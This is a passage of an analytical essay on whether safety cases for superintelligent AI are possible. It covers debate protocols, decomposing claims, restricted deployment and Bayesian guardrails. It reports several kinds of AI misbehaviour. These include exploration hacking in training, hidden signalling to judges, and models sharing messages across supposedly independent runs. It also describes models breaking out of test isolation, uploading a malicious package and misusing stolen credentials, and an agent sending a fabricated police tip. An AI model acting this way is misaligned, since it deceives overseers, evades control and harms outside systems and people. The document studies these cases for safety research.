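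In a safety case for a superintelligent system, the list of things not understood could become the longest part. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and remark that it may be useful to know that one can't understand a highly advanced AI. That knowledge would be useful mainly as a reason not to deploy the system. The capability-gap premise holds when the decision-maker can't understand the system, unless they have good grounds for trusting someone who does.

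### How inability arguments expire

DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document separate from the safety case, sets out a rule about future models. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart call this kind of margin a safety buffer. It is big enough only if

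growth between tests + error in measuring ability < gap between the alert level and the dangerous level

GPT-4 Turbo's results show how large the error alone can be. If the alert level on that benchmark had been 40% and the dangerous level 60%, the first testers would have measured 5% and seen no cause for alarm, although the model could already exploit 71% of the flaws. Barnett and Thiergart add that the warning signs and the dangerous ability may appear at the same time, in which case testing more often doesn't help.

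Inability arguments depend on models lacking abilities that developers are also trying to improve. A useful agent has to know a good deal about its situation, and one that can find subtle flaws in a company's code can probably also insert them. The argument therefore needs an expiry date or, as DeepMind's reviewers asked, a statement of what behaviour would invalidate it. Even then, expiry can come too late. RobotCorp's customers, for example, would still own the robots, because expiry doesn't undo what the system did while the argument held.

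A superintelligent system might conceivably be bad at stealth, but the definition of superintelligence gives no reason to expect this, and a developer could hardly rely on the system failing stealth tests as proof. Keeping the system from learning about its circumstances would be a restriction on its use rather than an inability.

The record so far consists of a few safety cases from two companies, written for general-purpose models under commercial pressure. It can't show whether some other argument would succeed, because a gap in one case need not appear in every future case. The rise from 32% to 43% in Anthropic's awareness scores also doesn't predict what a far more capable system would do when it suspected a test. But METR's agreement about the July 2026 models can't carry over to a system without their limitations. The developer of such a system would have to rely on safeguards or alignment,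 which contributed less to METR's confidence than the models' limitations did.

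## The reply that splits the safety claim into checkable parts

If a developer can't rely on a system's limitations, someone has to judge whether its work is honest and its behaviour safe. A superintelligent system's work may be too complicated for anyone to judge as a whole. Proponents of decomposition reject the capability-gap premise because they think the safety claim can be split into smaller claims that the evaluator can check. Theorems about interactive proofs and debates show that a weak judge can check claims much harder than it could settle alone. But these theorems assume exact questions or reliable judges, and the newest ones work best for arguments that can tolerate a few mistakes, whereas many safety cases fail if a single part fails.

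### Questioning a prover that may be lying

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Checking every relabelling for two graphs with 20 points each would mean ruling out about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

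Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

1. Secretly flip a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Relabel its points at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from.
4. Reject the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeat.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph could equally well have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore has a 1/2 chance of surviving one round and a 1/2^20 chance, about one in a million, of surviving 20. The verifier never has to compare the two graphs, but it must keep its coin flips secret from the prover.

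In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle in this way in polynomial time, with a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the network-verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied. So in principle, a prover with unlimited computing power could convince an ordinary computer that a neural network obeys a formal rule on every input, even if no short written proof exists. The theorem doesn't cover the problem that Bergsträßer and colleagues analysed for simplified transformers, which is EXPSPACE-complete and therefore outside PSPACE.

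The prover in this theorem may need exponential time, which no real AI system has. The verifier also needs the question as an explicit formula, because the protocol turns the formula into polynomials and tests them at random numbers. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that the theorem no longer holds when the verifier has to consult human judgement as a black box. One such case is judging whether a sensible person would approve of a research plan, since nobody can write a formula for that.

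### Two systems and a judge

Debate avoids the need for the missing formula by adding a second AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step of that function, then to a library that the step calls, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

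The same idea works for very long computations. Suppose a debater claims that a computation of 1,048,576 steps gives a certain answer, and states what the computer's memory held halfway through. The opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. With perfect play, debates of this kind let a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and finds that few are enough.

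The 2018 theorem assumes that the judge is right about the final question and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, the opponent may not know which half contains the error.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even if both know it exists.

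Suppose a number x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The opponent can use a fast test, Miller–Rabin, to learn that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. To show which interval the debater is wrong about, the opponent would have to factor x, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being hard. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but the danger comes from questions for which the judge has no such test.

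Doubly efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument. Both debaters then need only polynomial time, and the judge examines only a disputed step. But the guarantee covers only questions whose full argument is short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. For a large program, the argument would have to document how every part works.

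The judge can still have a lot of work to do. In the version for judges whose answers vary, a debater gives a probability at each step, and the opponent may challenge it. The judge then answers the disputed question repeatedly to check whether the probability was accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the formula for how many answers this takes. If an error in the steps changes the final probability by no more than its own size, the formula gives about 20 million. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a less cautious proof might lower it. But nobody can ask people the same question 20 million times, so an AI model would have to answer in their place.

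Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, narrowing debates but changes the opponent's task. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains only if it is right, and its gain is proportional to the size of the error. If the prover has hidden one false sub-claim among 1,000 and neither side can find it, the estimator gives each a 0.1% chance of being false. The prover can't point to any estimate that is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the trick.

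Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if an honest prover can answer every sub-question, the judge is right at the end, and the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the prover could still be wrong about the one that matters most. And the estimator may need much more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims at each level, which is about two million for seven sub-claims and about 10^18 for 20.

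The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each sub-claim. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error. A safety case that relied on the preprint would have cited a false theorem as proof.

### How much one mistake matters

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a number, ρ, to measure how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its sub-claims. If each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

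Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and the prover lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of all papers support it, so at least a quarter of the listed papers are errors. An opponent who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, and ρ is 4. Eleven random picks find an error about 96% of the time, whether there are a hundred papers or a million. If the prover lists only 50 of 99 papers, one error is enough to overturn the claim, so ρ is 50.

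In the new protocol, the opponent can reject any argument whose ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues there. If the argument has d levels, each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false claim. The opponent doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The prover must still be able to answer its own sub-questions, and the judge must be right about the last one.

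Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the judge is a black box and nobody has another way to find the flaw, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements.

This is a problem for the usual form of safety case, in which a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims. One error is then enough to defeat the conclusion, and ρ equals q. A case with three levels and seven necessary sub-claims under each claim has 343 claims at the bottom. A random debate would have a 1 in 343 chance of finding a single hidden error. Finding it with 95% confidence would take about 1,000 debates, so the evaluator would do better to check all 343 claims directly.

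A safety case with backups does much better. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, ρ is 1, because a disaster requires all three to fail together. However, developers can't always choose this structure. For example, the claim "The monitor would detect an attack, and staff would respond in time" is true only if both parts are true.

### The safety case sketch based on debate

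Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 what a safety case based on debate would need. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. Training rewards the system for winning debates, with an AI model that imitates human judges deciding who wins. The safety case rests on four claims, each of which combines theory with evidence that nobody yet has:

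| Claim | What theorems can support | What needs evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | Good strategies exist that need limited computation | Further training brings little improvement | Whether the system is holding back good arguments |
| A system that debates this well rarely gives wrong answers | True under the conditions of the debate theorems | Judges make few systematic errors | Whether the questions that matter have stable arguments |
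| Its error rate stays low in use | Limits on total losses if the training signal is right | Retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy | What to do when a single error is too many |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The expected number of bad actions at a given error rate | How many bad actions sabotage would take | Whether separate runs of the system can coordinate |

The biggest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking. A system might avoid trying some strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer would see the system's performance level off and conclude that training was complete. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this but say nobody knows how to do so reliably.

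The second claim has more support than in 2025 because the debate theorems now have corrected proofs, but it still depends on the judges. If they share a bias, training will teach the system to exploit it. The model that imitates them could also misrepresent their views, perhaps to help the system it is judging. The sketch would rule this out by arguing that the model is incapable of it, but that argument gets weaker as judge models become more capable. A prover might also use one word in different senses in different sub-claims, which a judge who sees only the last sub-claim wouldn't notice.

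The fourth claim limits the sketch to uses that can tolerate some errors. If 1% of a system's 1,000 actions may be bad, the developer has to show that ten well-chosen bad actions could not do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues also assume a system that is only slightly better than people, which lets them set aside the possibility that it manipulates its own training. They don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and it would be weaker still for a superintelligent system.

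A debate can do harm even when its verdict is accurate. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can adjust the probabilities it gives by less than the judge would notice and use the differences to convey unrelated information. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debater can therefore win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about another question. Comparing the debater's estimates across several rounds makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

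### Experiments with weaker judges

The theorems assume a judge who answers simple questions correctly, so experiments are needed to show how real judges perform. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models as judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, and the judge chose between them before and after the debate.

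| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People became more accurate after the debates, but guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%. They started below that because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so having an opponent seems to help. The weakest model in the table did far worse after reading a debate than before.

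Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a judge that alone held the correct answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that alone held the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. An evaluator made of many copies of one model may therefore be only a little better than one copy.

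According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without such an advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate might therefore help with superintelligent systems, which would know a great deal that their judges don't. But nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to exploit the judges.

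Training on debates can teach models to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Models that faced a critic learned to exploit the judge's mistakes less than models that the judge scored directly. They exploited weaker judges sooner, but an extra round of debate could make up for this. Without limits, however, the critic tended to learn to fool the judge. Researchers could measure this because mathematics problems have known answers, but for a question like "is this research plan safe?" they would have only the judge's verdict.

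These results show that debate can improve a weak judge, but none of them comes close to the reliability that a safety case for a superintelligent system would need.

### The cost of reaching agreement

People and an AI system have to agree on what the people want before anyone can judge whether the system does it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this agreement takes. In the model, N people and AI systems have to agree on M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. Agreement means that, with high probability, any two participants' expected scores differ by no more than ε.

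Even perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power need, in the worst case, a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable follows only if people have an enormous number of separate values. With 100 objectives, ten participants and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. It becomes prohibitive if, for example, every state of the world needs its own objective.

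The number of states, D, is a more serious problem. Nayebi proves a bound for a class of protocols in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, and this bound also grows in proportion to D when the participants start with different beliefs. A situation with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. If the safety claim splits into 20 sub-claims that depend on five features each, the total falls to 640 states, or 32 per sub-claim.

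Participants that learn by sampling face a worse limit, because their beliefs may differ only about a state so rare that finding it would take about e^D samples. When D is only 50, that is about 5 × 10^21 samples. Nayebi therefore advises developers to concentrate on the states that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover everything.

These bounds are worst cases, and they concern agreement rather than truth. An evaluator can accept a sound argument for one safety claim without sharing the system's expectations about everything else. People and a system can also agree and both be wrong. The bounds are a reason to keep safety claims few and narrow, but they don't show that a safety case is impossible.

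### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Dividing 100 features into groups of five works only if the groups don't interact. Suppose one AI agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send messages but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if they're able to communicate. Clymer and colleagues therefore have developers assess the risk from each subsystem and then separately assess the risk from interactions between them.

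Großmann makes the general claim that alignment doesn't compose, and cites experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but private conversations led some of them to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Flaws in the individual agents could therefore explain some of the results.

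Some properties do carry over to groups. If no agent in a building has a connection to the internet, a group of them doesn't have one either, however they cooperate. Leaking records is different because it combines two abilities that different agents can hold. A safety case can add a claim about the interaction, for instance that no channel connects the two agents, and support it with ordinary engineering evidence.

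It is hard to know which interactions need a claim, because even twenty components form 190 pairs and about a million possible groups. Engineers usually manage this by designing components that can affect one another only in a few known ways. A superintelligent system might find other ways, and its evaluators would have to foresee them. Großmann adds that the problem recurs at every level, because a group that is safe alone may cause harm once it interacts with markets, governments and other groups. This objection is serious for a claim about society as a whole, but less so for a claim about one system in a closed setting.

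### Dividing up the risk

Even if the parts fit together, their chances of error add up, as they did in Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack case. With 20 independent sub-claims that are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 80%.

Greenblatt's target allows a total risk of 0.25%. Dividing this equally among 20 sub-claims leaves 0.0125% for each. If a sub-claim is about a failure rate that people can test, the 3/n rule requires about 24,000 trials without a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. Splitting each sub-claim into 20, and each of those into 20 again, produces 8,000 claims at the lowest level, each of which needs about 9.6 million trials without a failure. There are no such trials for a claim like "the judges have no bias that the system could exploit". Splitting a claim therefore helps only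 if the smaller claims are enough easier to establish to make up for the stricter limits.

A developer can also offer separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, which just meets the target. But separate arguments can overlap, as Anthropic's four lines of evidence may do. If a flaw shared by two arguments has a 1% chance of defeating both, the chance that both are wrong is at least 1%, however good the rest of the evidence is.

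## The reply that restricts what the system may do

A developer can also narrow the safety claim instead of dividing it up. It may be impossible to show that a superintelligent system will never cause a catastrophe, whatever people ask of it. It is much easier to show that the system won't cause a collision if all it can do is set railway signals. Under restricted deployment, the open-domain premise does not hold, because the developer claims safety only for limited tasks, inputs, tools, duration or stakes. This already works for a few uses, however intelligent the system is, but not for most of the uses people want a superintelligent system for.

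### Four ways to claim less

Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, this might be dry motorways in daylight. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats the domain as central to designing for safety from the start, and offers a method for deriving it from data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for general AI models too, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It argues that assessing these models has become intractable because nobody states what they are for. Under this approach, the safety case has to prove that the system is safe under the listed conditions, and something else has to keep the system within them.

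Limiting the number of uses lowers the reliability that each use requires. Under Greenblatt's target of a 0.25% total risk, a system used for only 100 tasks may carry a risk of 0.0025% per task. By the 3/n rule, about 120,000 trials without a failure would support that risk level at 95% confidence. For a billion tasks, the same calculation requires 1.2 trillion trials. The limit on uses has to cover every copy of the system, and it fails if the system can leave something behind that acts after the last task, such as a program running on someone's server.

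In some settings a single error does little damage, so the developer only has to show that errors are rare and that the damage from each one is capped. If a system translates 10,000 product descriptions, gets 1% wrong and no error costs more than €50 to fix, the total cost is at most €5,000. The debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched relies on a setting of this kind. The cap is usually the hard part to prove. If the same system had access to the company's servers, one command could do far more than €50 of damage.

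Developers can also release a system in stages, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Suppose a system has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure, and assessors know nothing else about it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that it will complete another 9,000 without a failure is about 10%. Splitting the 9,000 tasks into small stages doesn't change this, because the chances for each stage multiply to the same 10%. Small stages help because the first failure may come while few people depend on the system, and the developer can then stop, provided that people notice the failure and survive it.

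The stages can also be levels of capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Here the system changes from one stage to the next, which is the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the dragon. Any plan for making a superhuman system safe, whether it relies on theory or experiment, has to generalise from something other than that system. Smaller steps reduce how far the plan has to generalise, but they don't remove the need to.

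### Turning "never" into a finite check

For example, a developer might use a superintelligent system to run a small railway yard. Nobody can prove that the system will never cause a collision if it can phone the drivers or persuade a signaller to go home. So the developer limits its output to setting ten signals to red or green once a minute. The yard has 20 track sections and five trains. Each train follows a fixed route and moves forward one section a minute unless a red signal stops it. A device called an interlocking refuses conflicting combinations of signals.

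The claim is now that no sequence of permitted settings ever puts two trains in the same section. Ten signals have 1,024 settings, so at one setting a minute, a single hour allows up to 1,024^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^180, which is too many to check one by one. What can happen next depends only on where the trains are, not on how they got there, so a program can check arrangements of trains instead. It starts from the morning's arrangement, tries every permitted setting, records each new arrangement and repeats the process from there until no new ones turn up. Five trains have at most 20^5, or 3.2 million, arrangements, so the program makes at most about 3.3 billion checks, which take about 55 minutes at a million checks a second.

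If none of the recorded arrangements has two trains in one section, the system can't cause a collision, however long it runs and whatever its goals are. The proof doesn't depend on the system's code, training or test record. It also applies to an unsafe system that would have passed all the same tests, so an evaluator doesn't need to tell the two apart.

The time needed for checking grows quickly with the number of trains. With ten trains instead of five, the same program could need about 330 years. Engineers have methods that avoid listing every arrangement, but a finite question can still take too long to answer, as Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem also shows. The claim covers only collisions, so the system could still hold every train at a red signal all day. The proof also assumes that trains stop at red signals, that the interlocking works and that the system has no other output.

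### Choosing the most cautious plausible theory

Most useful work takes place in settings that nobody can list so completely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes restricting an agent one action at a time. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. But the right estimate depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain.

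The guardrail therefore considers many theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. One of them is true and generated the data. Every theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers as observations come in. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority could outvote that person. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one. But then one mistaken member could block a safe action by overestimating its harm, so the guardrail ignores theories that the data have made too implausible.

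To decide which theories to keep, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

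for every action and at every time.

The proof works because data from the true theory rarely make that theory look very improbable. The reciprocal of the true theory's current probability doesn't rise on average as data come in, and a positive quantity with that property has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability, which is more than α, and the guardrail never drops it.

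A small example shows how cautious this is:

| Theory | Prior probability | Probability after the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 25% | 9% | 20% |
| D | 25% | 1% | 90% |

Averaged over the four theories, the chance of harm is about 2.9%. For 99% confidence in the bound, α must be below 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. Theory D is still above that level, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action, even though the chance of harm is 0.5% or less under the two most probable theories. With a million theories that start out equally probable, α would have to be below one in 100 million.

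Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. If each of 25 actions carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. To meet Greenblatt's 0.25% over 25 actions, the threshold would have to be about 0.01%.

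The bound handles one version of Goodman's riddle, in which one theory counts harm whenever it occurs and another counts it only when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both, so it doesn't have to choose between them. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

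All this assumes that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking this condition restates the safety problem, because an evaluator would already have to know that the system's picture of the world is adequate. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this critique under its rule against text written with language models. The objection is still fair, and Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly.

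A developer could try to meet the condition by counting every possible computer program as a theory. The list would then contain the true theory if some program can simulate the world. But a standard prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. A true theory 1,000 bits long would have a prior probability of about 10^-301, and for 99% confidence α would have to be below about 10^-303. Almost any action is deadly according to some theory that improbable, so the guardrail would block nearly everything.

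The condition is more reasonable in a restricted domain. In the game it held by construction, and railway engineers could list most of the ways signals and brakes fail. The bound therefore works better alongside a restriction than in place of one. Even then, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem.

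### A system that only predicts

The guardrail is part of a larger plan to build powerful AI that doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer or event. People could use it to do research, check the actions that agents propose, or help design safer superintelligent systems. If people build agents anyway, the paper suggests limiting their knowledge, scope of action and planning horizon.

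Predictions can affect the events they are about. A forecast that a candidate is certain to win might keep the candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. If training works as intended, this gives the system no reason to steer events towards its forecasts. But people in the real world would still read the forecasts and react to them.

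Bengio and colleagues also expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. If this is right, the safety case would become easier rather than harder to make as capability grows. An evaluator would still need evidence that a particular network had come close to that solution, and hadn't learned something that only looks similar on the training data.

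*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that a developer could turn the predictor into an agent with software that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries out the answer. No theorem about training can rule this out. A safety case for a Scientist AI would therefore need a separate claim about who can run it and what they can connect it to.

### Where the system ends

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that developers of highly capable AI can state such restrictions clearly. Long explains that engineers normally settle the system boundary, the operational design domain and the intended use early. The system boundary separates the system from its environment. If engineers draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for risks they can't control. Long argues that applying this method to advanced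 AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems that researchers study under the name "agent foundations".

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to decide where a system's boundary lies. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how models in a security test used an internal package manager as a message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, a single run, a run with its memory and tools, or the whole group. A safety case that treated a single run as the agent would have missed the danger.

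The domain is hard to define when an agent can work almost anywhere. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that designers of autonomous systems may not fully know the operating environment in advance. A capable agent can also change its environment, for example by installing software that gives it new abilities.

Intended use is often vague as well. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it made up a tip and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention submitting a form. A spam filter caught the tip. A list of permitted actions would have been safer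 than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have excluded actions nobody had thought of.

Long's objection is serious for general-purpose agents but has little force in the railway yard, where a page or two is enough to describe the system, its surroundings and its job. A developer can therefore avoid the problem, but only by choosing a use simple enough to describe.

### Isolation that failed

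A safety case that relies on restricting the system needs evidence that each restriction holds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

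Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of containing none of them. The search had missed some runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

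The restriction failed in these incidents because people relied on it without enough evidence that it was in place. A simple test from inside the environment could have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. They therefore don't show that isolation is impossible.

A backup can fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Mythos 5 repeatedly asserted that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the transcripts, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the event treated this claim as true and missed the incident. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught such behaviour reliably.

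At OpenAI, by contrast, the models got around restrictions that were working. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* reports that they evaded technical controls and compromised outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A third kind of failure occurred in a UK AISI test where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test.

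A restriction is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Brooker (2026) recommends surrounding an agent with deterministic software that enforces a fixed policy, so that no prompt or memory can get around it. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) calls external constraints naive, because an agent will treat them as obstacles to its task. Brooker has the better argument when the policy is correct and covers every way of taking a forbidden action. An agent can't change a payment filter's decision by arguing, but it can look for a bug in the filter or another way to move the money.

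Even a perfectly enforced policy can allow harm if it judges each action separately. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of individually approved operations can lead to a catastrophe that nobody approved. The railway check avoids this problem because it follows every sequence of settings, but an agent with hundreds of tools may have too many possible sequences to check. Developers can also add safeguards designed for a model they don't trust, but these need evidence too.

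### Answers that reach beyond the restriction

Isolation limits what a system can do directly, but not what people do with its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an oracle, an AI whose answers are its only effect on the world. It assumes that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. The second assumption is plausible, because in informal role-playing experiments the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often.

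One of the paper's solutions is an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. This leaves little room for manipulation, but whether an answer is safe can depend on the question. A wrong "yes" does little harm in reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but could be catastrophic in reply to "Is this vaccine safe for a billion people?" Free text is even harder to make safe, since a reply of 1,000 keyboard characters can take more than 10^1977 forms. Limiting how long the system runs doesn't solve the problem either, because a power station built to its design may operate for decades after the system is switched off.

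Some answers are safer because people can check them without trusting the system. For example, a developer could restrict a superintelligent system to writing formal proofs of theorems that people choose. Such proofs would be very useful, but their effects could still be unbounded, because a valid proof might contain a fast way to break the encryption that banks rely on.

### The pressure to relax restrictions

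Restrictions make systems less useful. Crooked Timber expects that in most cases companies will have to abandon many of the abilities that make agents attractive, such as logging in to websites and making payments. Gumbau Mezquita's conflict between safety and generality describes this commercial choice well, though it doesn't hold as a theorem about every system.

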